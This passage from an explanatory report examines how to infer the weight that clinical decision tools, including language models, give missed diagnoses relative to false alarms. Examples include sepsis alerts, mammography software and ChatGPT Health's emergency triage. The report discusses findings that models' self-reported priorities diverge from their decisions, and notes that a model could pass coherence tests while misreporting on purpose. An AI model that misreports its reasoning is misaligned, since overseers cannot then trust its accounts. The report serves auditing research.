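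A further assumption narrows the range. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, perhaps after rescaling, the slope at any point is:

slope = exp((z₁² − z₂²) / 2)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the false-positive rate and the sensitivity converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. For the sepsis model they are −1.16 and 0.31, which gives a slope of 1.86 and an implied ratio of about 16:1, or a threshold of 6%. Under the same assumption, the AUC would be 0.85, close to the 0.86 that Tuttle and colleagues measured.

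The same calculation helps to interpret differences between groups of patients. Among people without sepsis, the model flagged 9% of those aged 34 to 69 and 32% of those over 69. Sepsis was also more common in the older group (7.0% against 2.7%), and the implied ratios are similar, at about 15:1 for the younger group and 13:1 for the older one. The higher rate of false alarms in older people therefore doesn't show that the alert gives more weight to missed sepsis among them.

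All these ratios count patients. A nurse who responds to alerts may care more about how many there are, and one patient can set off several. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated predictions throughout each stay instead of only the highest score, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Acting on them is worthwhile only if a missed warning is at least 24 times as bad as a false alert. The patient-level estimate of 16:1 is also rough because, as the researchers warn, the figures behind it are not fully comparable. They cover the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the whole stay for everyone else.

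*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied a locally trained version in 198,494 hospital visits, without showing the scores to clinicians. The Youden rule gave a cut-off of 9 for all patients, 2.9% of whom had sepsis, and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. These cut-offs imply ratios of 33:1 and 9:1, although many patients are in both groups. (The paper calls its rule "Youden top left", which could also mean the point nearest the top left corner of the ROC graph. That rule would imply about 30:1 and 9:1.) The ratio also depends on the definition of sepsis. By the definition that American hospitals use for quality reports, only 1.2% of the patients had sepsis, and the Youden rule would imply 83:1.

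Wong and colleagues compared four health systems at the cut-off that gave each a sensitivity of 60%. They chose this target to make the systems comparable, but a hospital could easily adopt a similar one as policy. The last two columns are calculated from their results using the methods above.

| Health system | Prevalence | Cut-off | Specificity | Bounds on the ratio | Bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
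| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 7:1 to 49:1 | 15:1 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 3:1 to 32:1 | 8:1 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 3:1 to 65:1 | 9:1 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 4:1 to 131:1 | 12:1 |

The bounds overlap, so the ratios may not differ. If the estimates are right, though, the same target makes a missed case count almost twice as much in Michigan as in Oregon.

### Mammography software

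Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial program, ProFound AI, to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The women had 130 cancers, including those that appeared within a year of a clear result. The researchers set the cut-off by the Youden index and simulated recalling every woman whose score reached it.

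The data had 173 women without cancer for each woman with it, so the rule implies a ratio of 173:1, or a threshold of 0.6%. The software flagged 18.6% of the women, and the radiologists had recalled 3.1%. The weighting explains only part of this difference, because the software also found fewer of the cancers (84% against 88%) and so was worse on both kinds of error at this cut-off. The comparison favours the radiologists somewhat, because they had found most of the cancers in the data.

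The programme used three makes of X-ray machine, and the software gave systematically lower scores to images from one of them. Blum and colleagues also calculated a separate Youden cut-off for each machine. These cut-offs reduced the share of women flagged to 12.7% and found two more cancers. They weight one missed cancer the same as 158 false alarms on the Siemens machine, 164 on the Philips and 244 on the GE. The GE figure is highest only because a smaller share of the women screened on that machine had cancer, and it is based on 21 cases.

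The slope at the chosen cut-off is uncertain because there were so few cancers, but the published results allow a rough check. On the Siemens machine, raising the cut-off from the general value of 23 to 37 led to two more missed cancers and about 1,250 fewer false alarms, so the choice of 37 implies a ratio of at most about 630:1 between the weight of a missed cancer and that of a false alarm. On the Philips machine, lowering the cut-off from 23 to 16 led to four more detected cancers and about 195 more false alarms, so the choice of 16 implies a ratio of at least 49:1. The Youden ratios for both machines fall within these limits.

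Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used a different rule for Google's mammography system. For each British screening service, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest sensitivity within clinical and operational limits. In 115,973 women, 1.7% of whom had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%. These figures imply that one missed cancer was given the same weight as between 6 and 117 false alarms. The system's scores cannot be used to narrow this range because the model was not perfectly calibrated.

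The researchers then ran the system at two of the services without letting it affect patients' care. They had set the cut-offs using images from about 2016, and by 2023 the machines and the patients had changed. In the first two weeks the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the cut-offs to bring the system's rates closer to the readers', and the share of women it flagged fell to 6.7% and 10%.

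Raising the cut-off lowers the implied ratio for any given group of women, and here the cut-offs were raised without anyone reconsidering how bad it is to miss a cancer. The new cut-offs may still have been closer to the original weighting than the old ones would have been, if the newer machines had raised scores in women without cancer. Recall rates alone cannot show whether they were, so an auditor would have to follow the women who scored just above each cut-off and count how many had cancer.

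## Inferring a weighting from decisions

When a language model gives advice without a score, an auditor can examine only its choices. Researchers who study doctors have the same problem. A doctor who sends few patients for tests may be reluctant to raise false alarms, underestimate risk, or be bad at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Suppose that three doctors each see a patient whose true risk of pulmonary embolism is 20%, and none of them orders a scan:

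| Doctor | Estimate of the risk | Threshold for a scan | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ahmed | 20% | 30% | 2.3:1 |
| Dr Brown | 7% | 10% | 9:1 |
| Dr Clarke | 5% | 10% | 9:1 |

Dr Ahmed judges risks correctly but gives missed clots much less weight than the other two do. Dr Brown always estimates the risk at a third of its true value. Dr Clarke can't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones and estimates nearly everyone's risk at the clinic's average of 5%.

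An auditor could pick out Dr Clarke from patients' later records, because the few patients Dr Clarke scanned would have clots hardly more often than the rest. But the auditor could not use the records to tell Dr Ahmed from Dr Brown. Both scan exactly those patients whose true risk is at least 30%, so they miss the same cases and raise the same false alarms. The clot rate among patients at the margin would give a ratio of 2.3:1 for both. Economists call this an identification problem, because two explanations predict the same data and more data of the same kind cannot help the auditor choose between them.

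### Studies of human decisions

One way around the problem is to assume that the decision-maker has the probabilities right. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) did this for precancerous changes of the cervix. The method reverses the usual calculation by starting with an accepted practice and working out which losses would make that practice the best choice.

In this case, the practice is that a woman with a positive smear has a colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification. If that is positive she has a biopsy, and if the biopsy is positive she is treated. In an earlier conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and a sample of 624 women, assumed that this sequence was optimal, and worked backwards to a C/B ratio.

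Each alternative sets a limit on the losses if the sequence is to be the better choice. For example, anyone who prefers a biopsy to immediate treatment after a positive colposcopy must judge the net loss from treating a healthy woman to be at least 1.4 times the loss from a biopsy. Together, the limits implied that the harm of an unneeded treatment was at least 0.0862 times the benefit of a needed one, which is a cost ratio of at most 11.6:1, or a threshold of at least 8%.

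These bounds show which values would justify the practice, whether or not any doctor holds them. Swartz and colleagues also concluded in 2004 that the standard of care had a high benefit relative to its cost. The bound does not support this, because it sets a minimum ratio of harm to benefit and therefore a maximum ratio of benefit to harm.

It is harder to assume that every individual doctor judges risk correctly. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays in American veterans' hospitals. Patients there get a radiologist more or less by chance, so the radiologists' patient groups are comparable. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in how they weighed the two errors, they would work at different points on the same ROC curve,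 and those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases.

An auditor cannot tell how much a radiologist cares about missed cases from the number of diagnoses alone, because that number also depends on skill. Suppose ten of 100 patients have pneumonia. One radiologist diagnoses it in 12 patients and finds eight of the ten cases, while another diagnoses it in 20 and finds only six. The second radiologist may be less skilled, not more concerned about missed cases. Low skill can itself lead to more diagnoses, because a radiologist who worries about misses and cannot confidently rule out pneumonia has good reason to diagnose it when in doubt.

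Outcomes can therefore reveal poor discrimination, as they would for Dr Clarke. Separating values from mistaken probabilities requires a further assumption. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which data can reveal systematic mistakes even though researchers know neither a decision-maker's preferences nor what information the decision-maker had. It also derives a statistical test for these mistakes.

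Suppose a doctor weighs errors the same way for men and women. Of the women the doctor scans, 5% have a clot, and of the men the doctor does not scan, 15% do. Scanning the women implies that a missed clot is at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, while not scanning the men implies that it is at most 5.7 times as bad. No single ratio fits both decisions, so the doctor must be misjudging the risk of at least one group. If the doctor had a reason to weigh errors differently by sex, however, the same figures could reflect the doctor's values instead. The comparison would also not reveal the error of Dr Brown, who underestimates everyone's risk to the same degree.

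### Asking for the probability

Researchers can ask a language model directly for the probability that a patient has the disease. They can ask doctors too, but the question may influence the doctor's next decision. With a language model, they can ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer affects the other, and repeat each question as often as they like. They can also test every model on the same patients.

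Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, built a method on this. "Revealed preferences" is the economists' term for preferences inferred from choices. The researchers describe a patient in a sentence or two and ask for the probability of a disease. In a new conversation they give the same description and ask whether the model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. A model that says it cannot decide counts as deferring. There are thus three possible actions, and each has an expected cost at probability p:

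diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

ruling it out: p × cost of a false negative

deferring: cost of deferral

A model that always chose the cheapest action would have a sharp threshold. Real models are less regular and may diagnose a patient at 10% but not another at 30%. The researchers therefore use a logit model, a standard tool for analysing consumers' choices, which makes cheaper actions more likely but never certain:

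chance of an action = exp(−its expected cost) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all the actions

A computer then searches for the three costs that make the observed decisions most probable.

With only two actions, treating and not treating, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The logit formula then says that the log-odds of treating (the natural logarithm of the number treated divided by the number not treated) equal the expected cost of not treating minus that of treating. Suppose an AI treats 27 of 100 patients to whom it gave a 10% probability of disease, and 73 of 100 to whom it gave 30%. The log-odds are about −1 and +1. Writing FN and FP for the costs of the two errors:

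0.1 × FN − 0.9 × FP = −1

0.3 × FN − 0.7 × FP = 1

The solution is FN = 8 and FP = 2, a ratio of 4:1. The threshold is 20%, halfway between the two groups. At that risk, the AI would treat half of the patients.

Only the ratio of the two weights is meaningful. If the AI had treated 12 and 88 patients instead, the log-odds would be about −2 and +2, and the weights would double to 16 and 4. The AI would be more consistent, but it would still weigh a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues therefore report only the ratios of the false-negative and deferral weights to the false-positive weight.

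The method needs decisions that vary. If the AI had treated all 200 patients, the auditor could conclude only that its threshold was probably below 10% and its ratio above 9:1. Deferral can cause the same difficulty. If a missed case carries a loss of 8, a false alarm 2 and a deferral 0.8, deferring has the lowest expected loss at any probability between 10% and 60%. If the loss from deferral is close to zero, the AI nearly always defers, and the auditor can learn little from the few remaining diagnoses about how it weighs the two errors.

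### Four models and four diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They took the heart and diabetes cases from large public datasets. For the two childhood conditions they used probability models that a clinician had specified. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from Meta.

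They then checked how often each model's decision had the lowest expected loss, given its stated probability and a set of losses. The table shows the results for losses fitted to the model's decisions and for losses obtained by asking the model, either in general or for the particular patient.

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported, general | Self-reported, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
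| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, and the self-reported costs matched 24% to 60%. The self-reported costs usually gave missed cases more weight, relative to false alarms, than the decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions reflect fairly coherent goals but that their self-reports describe those goals badly.

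The comparison favours the fitted costs, which were chosen to suit those same decisions. Even so, they did worse than the per-patient self-reports in four of the 16 combinations of model and disease. For Llama on heart disease, they matched 50% of decisions, against 68% for the self-reports. This can happen because the fitting maximises the probability of the decisions under the logit formula, not the number of exact matches. The poorer match suggests that the formula described those decisions badly, and an auditor should not put much trust in a ratio from such a fit.

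A high match rate does not always indicate coherent goals, because any model that always defers will perfectly match a deferral cost of zero. Several models deferred almost every time under the basic prompt. For diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of cases and its self-reported costs in none, which suggests that it gave nearly the same answer to every patient. The match rate is informative only alongside the share of cases in which the model chose its most common action.

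The wording of the prompts also matters. For the forced decision, the models had to say whether the patient was "likely" to have the disease. Taken literally, "likely" means a probability above 50%, so a model that answered literally would appear to weigh the two errors equally whatever its priorities. For the self-report, the models had to say what the costs "should be" in a decision support system. A model could answer that sensibly and still act on other costs. The low match is still a good reason not to accept a model's account of its priorities as evidence of how it decides.

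An auditor could avoid the first problem by asking for an action with real consequences, such as ordering an echocardiogram. It is also hard to say what ratio anyone would endorse for stating that a baby has colic, because the harm of an error depends on what the parents or doctors do next. Yamin and colleagues later applied the method to emergency referrals, where the action is definite, and again found that default ratios varied with the model and its reasoning setting.

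### Supplying probabilities and costs

In another condition, the researchers added a probability to the decision prompt, either the model's own earlier estimate or the true frequency in the data. The models deferred less, the implied ratios changed substantially, and the decisions became much more regular. With its own estimate in the prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning made the decision its fitted costs implied in every case, up from 75%. The other three models did so in 85% to 95% of cases.

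This is a problem for the method, because repeating the stated probability should have made little difference if the model had already been acting on it. Perhaps the model had been using some other assessment of the patient, or perhaps it had the same assessment all along and the number made it more likely to commit to a decision. In either case, a ratio measured with a probability in the prompt does not describe how the model behaves without one. An auditor should therefore use the kind of prompt that patients or doctors will use.

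The researchers also tested steering, or changing a model's behaviour through its instructions. They stated the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral in the prompt, then fitted the costs again from the new decisions. They measured progress towards the requested ratio on a logarithmic scale, so a model that moved from 2:1 to 4:1 when asked for 8:1 had gone halfway.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to move about the right amount, between 80% and 120% of the distance to the target. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tended to stop short, and Llama tended to overshoot. A minority of ratios moved in the wrong direction, including 12.5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had these reversals most often. Reversals were more common for the ratio between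 the two errors than for the cost of deferral, so a prompt that stops a model from deferring may still leave it with the wrong balance of missed cases and false alarms.

Steering also tested whether the fitted costs were useful for prediction. For each set of requested costs, Yamin and colleagues calculated how much total harm would fall if the model adopted those costs and kept its stated probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model had actually adopted instead of the requested ones. They attribute most of the difference to models following the instructions imperfectly. The higher correlation is weaker evidence of predictive value because it relies on costs fitted to the same decisions whose harm is being predicted. The correlation of 0.56 comes from a genuine forecast and shows that the fitted costs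 contain some information about who will benefit from a new instruction.

The corresponding forecast for supplying true probabilities failed. The models that were predicted to gain most from better probabilities did not, and the correlation between predicted and actual gains was slightly negative, at −0.26. It reached 0.75 only after the researchers also accounted for the change in the models' implied weighting of errors. A hospital that gives a language model the output of a well-calibrated risk calculator may therefore also unintentionally change how the model weighs its errors.

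### Whether the model acts on the probability it states

The method works only if the AI acts on the probability it states. Suppose that in the worked example it acts on twice that probability, so that it treats 27 of 100 patients when it states a 10% risk but acts on 20%, and 73 of 100 when it states 30% but acts on 60%. The same equations then give weights of 3 for a missed case and 2 for a false alarm, a ratio of 1.5:1 instead of 4:1. As with Dr Brown, the auditor cannot see the gap between the stated risk and the risk behind the decision.

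Yamin and colleagues made several checks on their estimates:

- They added random noise to the stated probabilities. Noise that shifted them by about 10% on average changed the typical ratio under the basic prompt by at most 2.5%.
- They asked for each probability five times and used the average. The typical ratio changed by less than 2%.
- They asked for the probability with a set of costs in the prompt. This moved the probabilities more than repetition alone did, especially for Llama and DeepSeek-R1. The fitted ratios stayed similar for most models but changed more for Llama.

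The first two checks, adding noise and averaging, show that occasional random errors in the stated probabilities do little harm, because they largely cancel out. Neither check would reveal a consistent error, such as an AI always stating half the probability it acts on. The third check could detect a bias that depends on whether the prompt mentions costs, but a model that understated its probabilities under both prompts would pass.

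A companion paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), proposes two tests to find more direct evidence. The tests use the same models and diseases and require no assumption about the costs.

We can test whether an AI's stated probability reflects all the patient information that affects its decision. Suppose the AI gave 100 patients a 20% probability of disease and diagnosed 40 of them, and 20 of the 100 turned out to be sick. If its decisions depended only on the 20% and on chance, the diagnosed patients should be sick about as often as the others. If 12 of the 40 are sick (30%) but only 8 of the other 60 (13%), the AI must have used information that wasn't reflected in its stated probability.

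All 16 combinations of model and disease failed this test. The size of the failures was measured by how much adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was sick. It reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models, though for two of those the uncertainty range included zero. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the failures, because recalibration cannot add information that the stated probability lacks.

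The other test is whether, as the stated probability rises, decisions shift consistently towards actions that are better when the patient is sick. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, in which decisions may stay the same, and Llama's decisions for fever violated even that. The results were weakest for diabetes, which fits the near-constant answers described above.

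The paper proves that a model which passes both tests behaves exactly like some reasonably rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. It also notes that this does not prove the model believes them, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose. The worked example shows that a model can pass without any sophistication. An AI that always states half the probability it acts on passes both tests, because halving every number keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information. The tests are therefore good at finding probabilities that are incomplete or unrelated to decisions, but they cannot find a constant bias, which is the kind of error that distorts a cost ratio most.

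The probability may also change between the two conversations. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, examined this in six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, using cases from 20 datasets in medicine, finance and other fields. They first asked for a probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence, added how serious each type of error would be, and asked for a probability and a decision. The seriousness of an error has no bearing on whether a patient is sick, yet the models' probabilities shifted when this information was added. The models also made decisions that contradicted the probability in the same answer.

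The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the decisions that those probabilities and the stated costs implied. This made the models substantially more coherent, often in fields and with wordings that the training had not included. The paper describes the largest current models as imperfect but fairly coherent even without such training, so the problem is most serious for hospitals that run a small model on their own computers to keep patients' data private.

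An auditor can use the same design and ask the model for a second probability alongside its decision. If the two probabilities differ by more than the model's answers normally vary when a question is repeated, the first is a poor guide to the decision. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that the first is a good guide, because a model that gives the second probability and the decision together may adjust one to fit the other.

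### What remains if it does not

Suppose that the auditor in the worked example also learns which patients were sick. Of those to whom the AI gave a 10% probability, 5% had the disease, and of those to whom it gave 30%, 15% did. The same 200 decisions now lead to three different ratios:

| Probability used in the equations | Lower group | Higher group | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency of disease | 5% | 15% | 9:1 |
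| Probability the AI stated | 10% | 30% | 4:1 |
| Twice the stated probability | 20% | 60% | 1.5:1 |

The 9:1 ratio does not depend on the AI's own risk estimates. The AI treats half of the patients whose actual risk is about 10%, which is where a clinic with a 9:1 ratio would want its threshold. Such a clinic could be satisfied with the threshold's position, but not with the AI's inconsistency around it. Like the methods for reading a cut-off, the ratio describes consequences for patients, and the auditor can calculate it for any AI if outcomes are available.

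The 4:1 ratio is also still useful for predicting what the AI will do with a patient from the probability it states, whatever produces the decision. It can also show the direction of a change. If a new instruction lowers the stated probability at which the AI starts to treat from 20% to 10%, the AI has become more willing to treat. This holds even if the AI acts on a probability twice the one it states, provided that the instruction does not change that relationship.

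The auditor can no longer say why the AI decides as it does, and the effect of a repair depends on the reason. If the AI does act on its stated probabilities, it overestimates every risk by a factor of two and treats when its estimate reaches 20%. If a developer corrected only the overestimate, the AI would not treat until the true risk was 20%. The weight it gives a missed case relative to a false alarm would in practice fall from 9:1 to 4:1, and a clinic that had been content with the old threshold would see more missed cases.

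## Emergency triage by language models

In January 2026, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether it would send people with emergencies to hospital. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patients needed. Critics questioned the test, and a second team reanalysed the cases to see whether the tool had failed to recognise emergencies or had given too little weight to missing them.

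### The test

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians then assigned each of the 60 vignettes (written cases) to a level of urgency:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's appointment for the coming weeks
- C: get a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours
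- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

They settled on a single triage level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, the "edge cases".

Each vignette had 16 variants. The patient was a white or Black man or woman, with or without an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. Half of the variants included an anchoring statement, a remark that could bias the answer, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each of the 960 resulting prompts in a new conversation. They told the tool to rely only on the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

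For the vignettes with a single correct level, the results were:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

News reports disagree about the 35%. It is the share of non-urgent cases that the tool handled correctly, but it looks like a failure rate because the paper's abstract gives it straight after mentioning "the most dangerous failures". Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported it as a failure rate. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* said the tool told 64.8% of safe patients to seek immediate care. The tool told most of those patients to book a doctor's appointment, which was one level too high, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

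The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. The tool under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in 5 of 32. In one asthma response, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The tool could have underestimated the risk, or it could have required more certainty before sending someone to hospital.

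The researchers later added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergency scenarios, 17% of its responses under-triaged the patient.

Anchoring statements had a clear effect only in the edge cases, where 13.3% of recommendations shifted with such a statement and 3.3% without one. The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a model that compares variants of the same vignette; the raw percentages give about 4.5. Most shifts were towards less urgent care, as the abstract reports, but the majority was small (21 of 40). Of the 32 shifts with an anchoring statement, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with an anchoring statement (13.4% against 17.9%),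 though the difference could be due to chance. Anchoring therefore doesn't explain the missed emergencies. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

The tool was also erratic in a way that no weighting of missed cases against false alarms could describe. It showed a suicide helpline banner in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the same message included normal blood results.

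### Objections to the test

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that the main emergency result covered only two conditions. The referee added that the 16 variants had barely changed the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the tool 960 times. The 64 emergency responses are closer to four observations, each repeated 16 times, than to 64 separate patients.

The asthma label is also open to dispute. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a clinician who reviewed a sample of answers did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient. The three original physicians had based their label on asthma guidelines, so one dissenting opinion doesn't overturn it. But if level C were also acceptable for asthma, the tool's under-triage rate would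 fall from 52% to 8% (5 of 64 responses), and all five of those responses would be for ketoacidosis.

OpenAI objected to the format. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that a single recommendation from a single prompt does not reflect this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of format on six newer models, although not on ChatGPT Health. They used the original 60 vignettes in four formats, and the four emergency vignettes gave these results:

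| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

Two of the six language models being tested converted the free-text answers into letters. They gave a C to every answer they scored as under-triage, but many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, for which the scale has no letter, or to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that a rate that changes this much with the format reflects the measurement more than the models. They acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its score.

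ChatGPT Health chose its letters itself, so the scoring of free text cannot explain its misses. The requirement to choose a letter might explain them. In an earlier experiment by the same team with a different asthma case, three models chose the emergency letter in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts, yet recommended emergency care every time they answered freely.

Other evidence suggests that a conversational format is no safer. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well 12 models judge urgency, every model under-triaged more and over-triaged less when it answered conversationally instead of choosing an option. For GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, under-triage rose from 16.5% to 28.7%. Performance may be even worse with real users. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* cites a randomised trial in which a language model gave accurate advice on its own but did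 far worse when members of the public described the cases to it, partly because they left out information.

### Knowledge or weighting

Yamin and colleagues reused the same vignettes in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They reduced the four levels to one decision, whether to send the patient to the emergency department now, and excluded the 384 edge cases for which the physicians accepted either C or D. That left 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. None of the patients sent unnecessarily could have stayed at home.

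The version of the product used in the original study was no longer available, so the team queried GPT-5-mini and several other models directly. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a yes-or-no decision. They then used the choice model described earlier to estimate each language model's cost ratio.

The confidence score that ChatGPT Health gave with each letter would have been a poor substitute for this probability. It expressed confidence in the chosen letter, and the *Peer Review File* shows that it did not predict which answers to a given vignette were correct. Chatbots' confidence was no more useful in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), where they reported "high" confidence in all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency.

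The models' probabilities ranked patients very well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99. Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, models such as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues infer that the models differ from the tool mostly because they weigh these two errors differently, and that much of the tool's under-triage reflects a preference against unnecessary referrals.

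### The net benefit of each operating point

Neither team calculated net benefit, so the calculation below is this report's own, based on the published rates. It compares ChatGPT Health with a hypothetical model with the worst figure from each range, which catches 94% of emergencies and has a false-alarm rate of 28%.

Among 1,000 cases with the same mix as the 576, there would be 111 emergencies. ChatGPT Health would catch 53 of them and make 89 unnecessary referrals. The imaginary model would catch 104 and make 249 unnecessary referrals, or about 3.1 more unnecessary referrals for each additional emergency caught. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who considers a missed emergency more than about 3.1 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

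| Cost ratio | Threshold | ChatGPT Health | Imaginary worst-case model | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 33% | 0.009 | −0.020 | −0.333 |
| 5:1 | 17% | 0.036 | 0.055 | −0.067 |
| 10:1 | 9% | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.022 |
| 20:1 | 5% | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.067 |

If missing an emergency is considered 10 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral (10:1), the imaginary model's advantage is equivalent to finding 35 more emergencies per 1,000 cases without any extra referrals. Sending everyone to the emergency department would be better than following ChatGPT Health at ratios above about 14:1, and sending no one would be better at ratios below about 1.7:1.

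The figure of 3.1 depends on how common emergencies are. They made up 11% of these cases, and another referee of the original study noted that most questions from consumers are less urgent. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rates, the break-even ratio would be 7.4:1 if 5% of users had an emergency and 39:1 if 1% did. The false-alarm rates would probably fall, since a population with fewer emergencies would have more people with sore throats, whom the tool never sent to hospital. A hospital or regulator choosing between these tools would need to know the mix of cases that actual users bring.

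### What the weighting does not explain

A higher cut-off for referral should reduce both false alarms and the number of emergencies caught. But ChatGPT Health caught about half as many emergencies as the other models, while its false-alarm rate of 10% was only slightly below the lowest rate among them, 12%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the sepsis alert, a model with an AUC of 0.95 would catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. ChatGPT Health caught 48%, and changing its cut-off could not close that gap without raising the false-alarm rate.

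Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool falls below the curve for GPT-5-mini and suggest that it may not have followed a single consistent weighting. The product's instructions and safeguards, which OpenAI has not published, could also have affected its answers, and so could the question it was asked. ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels, one of which was a doctor's visit within 48 hours, whereas the other models had to answer yes or no to whether the patient should "be admitted to the emergency room now". A model that would have chosen C for the asthma patient might well answer yes if its only other option were no.

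The team's estimates make a simple preference against referrals less likely. Under the yes-or-no prompt, the estimated default ratios for the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models all moderately or strongly favoured avoiding missed emergencies. If GPT-5-mini did run the product, something about the product or the prompt changed the model's behaviour.

The high AUCs also warrant caution, because they show only that the models ranked four emergency vignettes, each in 16 variants, above most of the others. Missing every variant of one emergency vignette would lower a model's sensitivity by 25 percentage points.

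In a second analysis, Yamin and colleagues added the textbook emergencies and the extra suicide scenarios, and counted every case for which the physicians accepted either C or D as an emergency. This gave 640 emergencies among 1,248 cases. The AUCs of the models with high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94, and the operating point moved to 42% of emergencies caught with 8% false alarms. (The paper attributes these two figures to GPT-5-mini, but they match ChatGPT Health's published answers.)

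The change of definition also changes the ratio that the tool's decisions imply. If we compare its operating point with referring everyone and referring no one, as for the sepsis alert, the ratio is between 1.7:1 and 14:1 in the first analysis and between 0.2:1 and 1.5:1 in the second. Missed emergencies appear to carry much less weight in the second analysis, largely because over half the cases now count as emergencies. Many of the answers it counts as misses are ones that the physicians had accepted as reasonable.

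### Telling the models what an error costs

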